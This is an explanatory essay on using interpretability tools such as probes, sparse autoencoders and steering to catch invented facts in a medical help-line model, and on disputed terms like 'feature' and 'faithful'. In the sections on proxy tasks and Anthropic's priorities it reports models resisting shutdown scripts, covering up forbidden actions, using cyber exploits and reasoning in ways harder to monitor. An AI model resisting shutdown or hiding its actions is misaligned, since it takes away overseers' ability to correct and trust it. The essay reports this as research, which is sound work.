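# Putting interpretability research to use in deployed AI systems: tools, methods and shared terms

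## What interpretability research produces

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. Developers design a training process, which sets billions of numbers inside the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers rarely understand the resulting mechanisms. Research into those mechanisms produces explanations people can read, detectors that mark certain outputs or internal states, and ways to change the model. These results can help an organisation that runs a model decide whether to release it, whether to hold back a particular answer, how to repair a fault and when to return to an earlier version, though a result that helps with one of these decisions can be useless for another.

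Suppose a patient help line answers medical questions with a language model of about 70 billion parameters. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the numbers inside it, so the help line can run it on its own machines. It writes 1,000,000 replies a day of about 300 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). One reply in 1,000 states an invented medical fact, such as a drug interaction that does not exist. That makes 1,000 bad replies a day, and nobody at the help line knows which ones they are.

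### From tokens to activations

The model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 attention heads per layer, the same figures *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. This shape is common for models of this size. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists 80 layers and 64 heads for Qwen2.5-72B.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of 8,192 numbers. The list then passes through the 80 layers in turn, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Suppose the lists held three numbers instead of 8,192. A token starts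 as (1, 0, 0), one part of a layer adds (0.5, 1, 0), another part adds (0.5, 0, −1), and the total is now (2, 1, −1). That total is an activation, the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it and starts again. A help-line reply takes about 300 rounds of this process.

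Each layer has two parts, the attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. In the question "My son is four, how much can he take?", a head working at "he" might draw 90% of its input from "son", which makes information about the child available at "he". The MLP works on one token at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates it with transforming information and retrieving facts. In Meta's model, each MLP contains 28,672 units, or neurons.

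The 70 billion parameters, also called weights, stay fixed once training ends and are the same for every patient. Activations exist only while the model runs, and they differ from token to token. If we count one list of 8,192 activations for each of its 80 layers, the help line's model produces 655,360 activations per token, or roughly 197 million per reply. Anyone who holds the weights can record all these activations, but they come without labels. Elhage and colleagues developed their account using toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The additive part of the account also applies to large models, but they thought a full understanding of such models was a very long way off.

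### Explaining one output from outside

Researchers in the older tradition change a model's input, observe the output and infer what mattered. They don't examine the model's internals, so their methods work on any kind of model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, Molnar calls such methods model-agnostic.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. For example, a model that estimates the chance of flu might output 0.10 with no information, 0.30 given sneezing alone, 0.20 given a headache alone, and 0.60 given both. Sneezing raises the output by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added after the headache, so SHAP credits it with the average, 0.30. The headache gets 0.20 by the same method, and these contributions plus the initial 0.10 add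 up to 0.60. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive form meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input whose effect grows does not lose credit.

LIME makes many altered copies of a single input, for instance with some words deleted, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model on inputs close to the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed the prediction for one message to words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which could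 not be detected from its accuracy alone.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of 30,000 but would have granted it at 34,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes these explanations for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

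Attribution methods such as SHAP suit a model that outputs one number better than they suit a help line. A help line's reply runs to 300 tokens, so somebody must first choose a number to explain, perhaps the probability of "500" in "500 mg". Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that these methods show which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. If the model invents a dose limit for ibuprofen, learning that the word "ibuprofen" in the question was influential does not help much.

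### Studying the internals

Sharkey and colleagues describe a shift in the question that researchers ask, from why a model made one decision to how it solves a whole class of problems. Work on the latter usually goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability, though usage varies. (A separate line of research builds models that are interpretable by design, which is no help to an organisation that already has its model.)

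The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products (a dot product), and adds a constant. For example, if a token's activation is (2, 1, −1), the probe's weights are (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) and the constant is −2, the sum is 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns this into a score of 0.88. Another token, with activation (0, 1, 1), gives a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12.

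In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes of exactly this form on Llama-3.3-70B, a close relative of the help line's model. The probe uses activations from layer 76 of 80 to score each token as the model produces it, in order to flag invented names, dates and citations. To label the training data, they had another AI model check each of these items by web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. On medical questions from outside the training set, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, which means a randomly chosen invented item had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

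A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Reading neurons directly is also difficult, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate them. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Our (2, 1, −1) might become 2 × (1, 0, 0) plus 1.4 × (0, 0.71, −0.71), with every other feature at zero. A researcher might then find that the texts in which the first direction is strong all mention dosages, and label it accordingly. For a width of 8,192, a dictionary eight times as large would hold 65,536 features. The settings that Barez and colleagues report for one common type of SAE leave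 between 32 and 150 active at a time. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* reports that Anthropic, which Amodei heads, found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model and suspected that even a small one may contain a billion concepts.

A circuit is a set of features and components, together with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Patching is the standard way to check such an explanation. Suppose the model scores "Austin" 4 points above "Sacramento". A researcher runs the question again but replaces one activation with the corresponding activation from a question about Oakland, and the lead falls to 1 point. The 3-point drop measures how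 much that activation mattered.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Anthropic once used it to amplify a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. With the small numbers above, subtracting the probe's weights from (2, 1, −1) gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and lowers the probe's score from 0.88 to 0.32. That drop follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't guarantee that the reply contains fewer invented facts.

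### Which product serves which decision

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can correct errors that probes detect in a model's activations. They used medical questions and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised in medicine. Probes on the activations just before the answer began could tell wrong answers from right ones with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.86. Steering along several directions associated with wrong answers, in 16 combinations of model and dataset, gave no reliable improvement. Steering the neurons most associated with errors did not do meaningfully better than steering random ones. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the errors across seven models.

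Steering works for some things, as the bridge example shows, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which a single direction moves a model towards or away from refusing requests. Invented facts may be harder to fix this way, because changing the activations is unlikely to supply a fact that the model never learned. Neither study rules out other repairs, such as further training, but the help line should not assume that a good detector will also provide a repair.

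| Decision | What the help line needs to know | Product that could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Whether good test results rest on sound grounds, and how often invented facts will occur | An explanation; a detector run over test replies |
| Hold or escalate a reply | Whether this particular reply probably contains an invented fact | A detector, with an explanation for the clinician who reviews the reply |
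| Repair the model | Which change would reduce invented facts without other harm | A way to change the model, with an explanation to locate the fault |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Whether the new version is worse than the old one | A detector applied to both versions |

Holding replies is the use closest to existing research, but it is still hard. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of real items, Obeso and colleagues' probe caught 65% of the invented ones in medical text. These rates are for single names and dates, not whole replies. If the same rates applied to replies, the help line would catch about 650 of its 1,000 bad replies each day and hold up 99,900 good ones. When they used a more elaborate version of the probe to stop answers midway, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they considered the method unready for production.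 Sending flagged replies to a second check is gentler than blocking them, but it requires someone to do the checking.

A probe also has to outperform signals that are easier to compute, such as confidence measures based on the model's output probabilities. Studies disagree on whether probes do. *Detection Without Correction* found that confidence measures detected errors better than probes in every model above 410 million parameters. The probe's only advantage there was that its score is available before the answer starts. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did much better than the other signals on long answers (0.87 on general questions, against 0.71 for the best alternative). The gap was smaller on short trivia questions, and in an 8-billion-parameter model a plain uncertainty measure narrowly beat the linear probe. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. If so, the help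 line's 300-token replies are closer to the case where probes do well.

Rolling back requires the least interpretability, since the help line can restore the old version first and look for the cause afterwards. If flags rise by a third after an update, the model may have got worse, or the update may have shifted the activations so that the old probe no longer reads them correctly. Running the new version's replies through the old version, and applying the probe to the old version's activations, can help separate the two. Obeso and colleagues found that their more elaborate probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when they scored text that a different model had written.

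## Choosing a decision the research can inform

An organisation that picks a technique before deciding what to use it for can easily end up with the wrong tool, since a method that detects a problem well may not help fix it. Starting from a decision also lets researchers test whether their work improved that decision.

### How much of the research gets used

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tried to measure how much interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text. They built a citation graph of over 185,000 papers, starting from all those published at two of the field's main conferences between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and annotated 556 papers by hand. They found that researchers in other areas often cite interpretability work, regard it as important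 and have based many new methods on its findings. But highly influential papers from outside interpretability tended to mention its findings without depending on them.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe this impact as predominantly conceptual, because most of the citing researchers do not credit interpretability work with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Two of the paper's authors, Mosbach and Geva, also worked on the citation study. That study measures influence on other researchers, so it would not capture a company changing a release after reading an interpretability result.

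Orgad and colleagues add a figure from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. The share across the whole field could be much higher, since people who submit to a workshop on actionability have presumably tried to be practical. But one reviewer's complaint was enough to count a paper, so the figure may also overstate the problem.

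They blame incentives first. A conference can accept a paper solely because its method is new, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Most of machine learning requires new methods to show gains on benchmarks, but interpretability has few agreed standards. As a result, many studies use small models and explain the choice of a single next token, whereas a help-line reply takes about 300. Many also compare a new technique only with other interpretability techniques, although prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better on AxBench, a benchmark that includes both kinds of technique.

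Deploying these methods takes someone who understands model internals and the specialised software. Most of the methods also require the model's weights, which the developers of the most powerful models usually keep private. The help line has the weights, but it may have nobody on staff who can train a probe.

### What counts as actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards some goal other than interpretability. An insight can be a finding, an explanation or a method. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. So if the help line already sends every reply about children's doses to a pharmacist, a probe that flags the same replies doesn't lead to an action, even if it is very accurate.

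Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation, and both are matters of degree. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" up to an exact procedure with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something outside interpretability. A finding that models represent invented drug names differently from real ones would score low on both. The rule "Hold any reply in which the layer-76 probe scores a token above 0.9" is concrete but untested. If the help line tries that rule for a month and fewer invented facts reach patients, without seriously delaying replies, the rule scores high on both.

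Orgad and colleagues don't treat a low score as a failure. One of their examples is a 2021 study that described a model's MLPs as a kind of memory, in which certain patterns retrieve certain content. The study recommended no particular action, but other researchers later built on it to edit individual facts in a model's weights, and that work scores high on both dimensions. Orgad and colleagues give no example of work that is well validated but vague, presumably because an action has to be specified before anyone can test it.

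Someone also has to take the action. Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences, and the right-hand column below adds who each would be for the help line.

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need | At the help line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour | The engineer who retrains the model |
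| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors | The engineer who decides when the system holds a reply |
| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning; refine workflows | Explanations in the terms of their own field | The clinician who reviews held replies |
| End users | Trust or override an output | Short reasons in everyday language; controls for adjusting the model | The patient |
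| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system | The regulator who asks how many invented facts get through |

The measure of success depends on the kind of action. If the action changes what the model outputs, Orgad and colleagues want the method to beat ordinary alternatives, such as prompting or light fine-tuning, on measures such as accuracy. They call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve". They also want explanations to be faithful, which researchers can test by intervening on the components an explanation names and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A finding should generalise to other random seeds, inputs and model sizes. It should also be specific, so an edit that stops the model inventing drug interactions shouldn't make it worse at explaining what a drug is for.

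If a person will use the output, the criterion is whether it helps them do their job better, and finding out usually takes an experiment with people. They have to understand the explanation, and even a perfectly faithful one can be unusable. The explanation also has to be stable, because if the stated reason for holding a reply changes when someone corrects a comma, the clinician will soon stop reading the reasons. For policy, the criterion is whether interpretability makes oversight cheaper or more feasible than blunt measures such as suspending a system.

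Few results will meet all of these criteria, and most don't need to. A probe can detect invented facts better than any alternative without faithfully explaining why the model invents them. Such a probe is good enough for deciding which replies to hold back, but not for deciding how to fix the model.

### The checklist at the help line

Orgad and colleagues finish with a checklist for researchers: define a clear goal, identify the audience, propose concrete actions, validate them in realistic settings, and judge the result by the measures above. The help line can go through this checklist before spending any money.

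The goal is to reduce the number of replies that contain an invented medical fact, currently 1,000 a day. "Understand why the model invents facts" would not work as a goal, because the help line's staff couldn't tell when they had achieved it. The audience is the engineer who decides which replies to hold and the clinician who reads them.

Choosing the concrete action is harder. Having clinicians read every reply that the probe flags would take about 210 eight-hour shifts a day at one minute per reply, based on the earlier estimate of 650 bad replies and 99,900 good ones flagged daily. The help line can therefore reject this plan before anyone trains a probe. It might instead check flagged replies automatically against a drug database and send only the mismatches to a clinician.

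To validate that plan, the help line would count the invented facts that get through with and without the check. A realistic test would use whole replies to its own patients, including replies to misspelt questions, and measure how long the check delays urgent advice. Flagging the same number of replies at random would catch about 100 of the 1,000 bad ones, so catching 650 is a large gain over that baseline. A much stronger baseline is to run every reply through the database check without the probe. If that is practical for a million replies a day, the help line doesn't need the probe.

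### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The help line can, in principle, directly measure what it cares about, but researchers who worry about future AI systems can't, because those systems don't exist yet. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has this problem, since its main aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, to turn out well. In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a meaningful intermediate goal, called a "North Star", and then a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, if the North Star is finding hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to find a hidden goal that other researchers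 have trained into a model, without being told what it is. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

The team drew this lesson partly from its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of its 2024. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The numbers improved, but some error always remained, and nobody could say how much was tolerable. The team learned more by trying SAEs on actual tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place. The team decided that this benefit did not justify the field's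 level of effort on SAEs, and cut back its own work.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The help line's test set could have a similar problem. If 1 in 1,000 replies is bad, pharmacists would have to read about 200,000 replies to collect 200 bad ones. It would be far less work to ask the model about drugs that don't exist and use its answers instead. But a probe that does well on those answers may only have learned to recognise made-up names, and could miss an invented interaction between two real drugs.

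The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including those that never look inside the model. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The model did this even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation. But its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. This explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

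Among methods that use the model's internals, a simpler one can also match or beat a more complex one. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did not beat a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. Under the rule, the help line should first try an instruction in the prompt, a database lookup before the model answers, and an ordinary text classifier, then a probe, and only then anything more elaborate.

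### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new ways of describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

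A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons that concern the models more than the research. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but this method may be becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including by using cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

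This complicates the advice to start simple. Reading the written reasoning was enough to explain the shutdown case, which involved a 2025 model. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, this easiest method will fail more often, and methods that read activations will compare better with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, the natural language autoencoder. It pairs a model that turns an activation into text with one that turns the text back into an activation. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

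### The case for understanding first

Just over a week after DeepMind's announcement, David Bau of Northeastern University published *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that research should follow curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to actionable insights.

Some of the history that Orgad and colleagues themselves cite supports Bau. Later editing methods built on the 2021 work on MLPs as memories. Research into how transformers work uncovered induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and this discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a competing architecture. Even the help line's probe has a similar background. Obeso and Ferrando were exploring hallucinations with SAEs when they stumbled on the signals for familiar and unfamiliar names, and both later worked on the detector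 for invented names. These examples are all successes, though, and nobody has counted the explorations that produced nothing useful.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and that they would have been badly served by considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

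In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the interpretability researcher Leo Gao defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each experiment yields a little information and the programmer can hold a mistaken assumption for a long time. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a proper debugger, which exposes many mistaken assumptions at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model behaves well either because it has good aims or because it is hiding bad ones. Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

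Newer research suggests that the ambition may be less hopeless than it seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the classic evidence for features packed together arbitrarily. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports another Goodfire result, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The same post cautions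 that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

Google DeepMind agrees with this side that part of the field should do curiosity-driven work, and says its own members disagree about how large that part should be. But it claims that most researchers already lean that way, so one more pragmatic researcher would add more than one more curiosity-driven one. The two sides disagree more sharply about how to measure progress. For Gao, progress means finding circuits that are simpler and still faithful to what the model does, which researchers can achieve without improving performance on any practical task. DeepMind would judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, like any other work. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks researchers have to choose: "Either commit to understanding the machine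 or commit to moving the metric." That seems too stark, since finding a hidden goal in a model is both a measurable task and a test of understanding.

Orgad and colleagues judge success by whether a decision turned out better than it would have with ordinary methods. Anthropic's team now looks mainly for research that could help with safety work within about 18 months. Bau thinks a discovery can be worth making years before anyone has a use for it. That is a reasonable way to run a university laboratory, but the help line has to decide this month whether to release a model.

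### When interpretability is the wrong tool

Often the best fix for a model is better training data. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind calls better data an extremely strong baseline and says that researchers who use internals to influence training must always compare against it. If the help line's model lists nonexistent drug interactions because its training data included too few real ones, more examples or access to a drug database would address the cause. Interpretability is more likely to help where good data is hard to produce, as with realistic safety tests, because capable models increasingly detect that they are being tested.

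Interpretability is also a poor choice when the decision requires a guarantee. DeepMind considers it good for qualitative insights but not for complete or precise explanations, so it picks goals that don't need high-confidence explanations. Finding out why a model did one harmful thing is more realistic than proving it will never do another. If a regulator demanded proof that the help line's model could not invent a dose, no existing interpretability method could provide it. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even for open-weight models.

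An organisation that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it has to rely on inputs and outputs or on whatever the provider offers. In other cases the research is premature. DeepMind expects that models will eventually reason in vectors instead of words, which would make interpretability more important. But it is unclear which of today's experimental models resemble the future ones, and the team thinks it is difficult to do much useful work yet.

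Interpretability work is a waste of money when no possible result would change what anyone does next. If the team running the help line has already decided to replace its model next month, it does not need an explanation of the old model's mistakes unless it expects the new one to repeat them.

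## Agreeing on terms

A relevant result can still mislead the people making a decision if they understand its terms differently. Suppose an engineer at the help line tells colleagues, "We found the hallucination feature." The manager who approves releases may think the engineer can now switch the fault off. A clinician may expect every reply that triggers the feature to contain an invented fact. The engineer may only mean that the model's activations tend to be stronger along one direction when it makes something up. The research literature could support each of these interpretations.

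### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Some concern transparency, or whether a person can understand how the model works. In the strictest version, someone could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. The help line's model falls far short of this, since producing a single token takes roughly one multiplication for each of its 70 billion weights, which would take more than 2,200 years at one per second. In a weaker version, each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. Other ideas concern post-hoc explanations, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases, which provide useful information about a finished model without necessarily showing how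 it works. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, as when a doctor justifies a diagnosis although nobody can follow the computation in the doctor's brain.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something "in understandable terms to a human". Interpretability then depends on the audience, since a pharmacist may understand an explanation that a patient does not. Sharkey and colleagues instead define someone as understanding a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. An explanation that only a specialist could follow would meet this definition if the specialist's predictions came true.

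Many researchers use "explainability" as a synonym for interpretability. Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models that are simple by design, distinguishes the terms, saying that people can interpret such a model but can only explain a black box. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that most machine-learning researchers have abandoned this distinction.

Official definitions also differ. In its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (January 2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms" underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the "meaning" of the system's output in the context of its purpose. By these definitions, most of what researchers call mechanistic interpretability is work on explainability. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines explainability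 as the ability to express the "important factors" behind a result in a way that humans can understand. A list of influential words from SHAP could meet the ISO definition but not NIST's, because it does not represent a mechanism.

"Transparency" is probably the riskiest of these words in a contract. NIST and ISO use it mainly to mean that people can get information about the system. Suppose a hospital will only refer patients to a help line that uses a "transparent" model. A compliance officer who follows NIST would approve a model with published weights, good documentation and a known error rate, but a researcher who follows Lipton would reject it because nobody can say how it arrives at a dose.

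### Mechanistic

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. They find four current uses of the term. The strictest requires evidence of cause and effect inside the network, so it excludes a study that only correlates activations with outputs. A looser technical use covers any research that looks at a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to the work of a community that grew up around AI safety and long published mainly on blogs and forums, and the other refers to interpretability research in general.

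The cultural uses produce odd classifications. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper Nanda credited with the technique. Some causality researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must trace the whole path from input to output. That would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, because they are only one part of such a path. Sharkey and colleagues use "mechanistic" for research into the mechanisms that let a network generalise, a technical sense that doesn't quite match any of the four.

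Suppose a company offers the help line a "mechanistic hallucination monitor", which turns out to be a probe on layer 76. The description is accurate in the looser technical sense of "mechanistic", and a buyer who only wants to flag replies for checking gets what they expected. But a buyer who understands the word in its strict sense may believe that the probe has located the cause of the hallucinations, and pay engineers to suppress the direction it detects. The experiments on medical questions described earlier suggest that this money would be wasted.

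### Feature and circuit

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call features, including single neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of a circuit. They are alike in that a researcher can intervene on all of them. The paper attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network, so a better glossary wouldn't resolve it.

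People also use "feature" for properties of the input. In older machine learning, a feature was a piece of data given to the model, such as a patient's age. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends separating the vehicle, the component inside the model, from the content, what that component represents. For example, the direction that Anthropic amplified is a vehicle, and the Golden Gate Bridge is its content. Whether a vehicle has the content its label suggests is an empirical question, but the phrase "the hallucination feature" makes it sound settled.

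*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as a node in a causal graph, with an input side (when it is active) and an output side (what it changes). This distinction matters for repairs, and much of the evidence for labels covers only the input side. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines the automated procedure that Anthropic has used to score features from sparse autoencoders. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, and the feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A feature could therefore score well without affecting the output.

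At the help line, the clinician who takes "feature" to mean something the reply contains might block every reply that triggers it. At the rates used earlier, fewer than 1 in 150 blocked replies would contain an invented fact. An engineer who takes "feature" to mean a direction with unknown error rates would ask for those rates before blocking anything.

Papers also define "circuit" differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of circuit analysis as finding the minimal subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal definition that requires a causal graph to reproduce the model's output but not to be minimal. Under this definition, a researcher can add a variable that contributes nothing to the output and still have a circuit.

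A minimal circuit is not necessarily unique. Suppose that either of two attention heads is enough to make the model state an invented dose limit. One team finds a circuit through the first head, another finds one through the second, and both circuits are minimal. A manager who reads "the circuit for invented doses" may have the first head disabled, and the model will go on inventing doses through the second. In experiments, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found such non-uniqueness at every stage, both in where a computation happens and in what it computes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. The evidence therefore usually supports the clumsier phrase "a circuit that reproduces this behaviour on these prompts" rather than "the circuit".

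### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often fail to say which of these they are evaluating. They also found that papers use different terms for faithfulness or something close to it, including "fidelity", "trustworthy", "transparency" and even "accountability". They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation. If the judge wrongly believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning, it does more damage than an unconvincing one would have.

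Neither human approval nor better user performance can show that an explanation is faithful. People who could already tell how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation, so their approval isn't good evidence. As for performance, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better because they would trust the answers with more sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

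If the help line had such a system, its clinicians would be right to keep using it to decide which replies to check. But an engineer who assumed the highlights were faithful would look for the fault in how the model processes commas. Both would do better to call the highlights "useful" than to call them a "good explanation".

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312, 2021) makes a similar distinction. Its principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that users should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"), and that the system should operate only within the conditions for which it was designed. A supplier who claims that its product "provides explanations, in line with NIST" may have satisfied only the first and easiest of these.

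Researchers who study circuits often use "faithful" more narrowly, to describe a circuit that closely reproduces the full model's performance on some task. Both heads above would count as faithful in this sense. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation simplifies, it will be wrong about some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. For the help line, that might mean trusting an explanation for questions about common painkillers but not about rare drug interactions. Measuring this is part of testing a finding.

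### Causal abstraction as a common language

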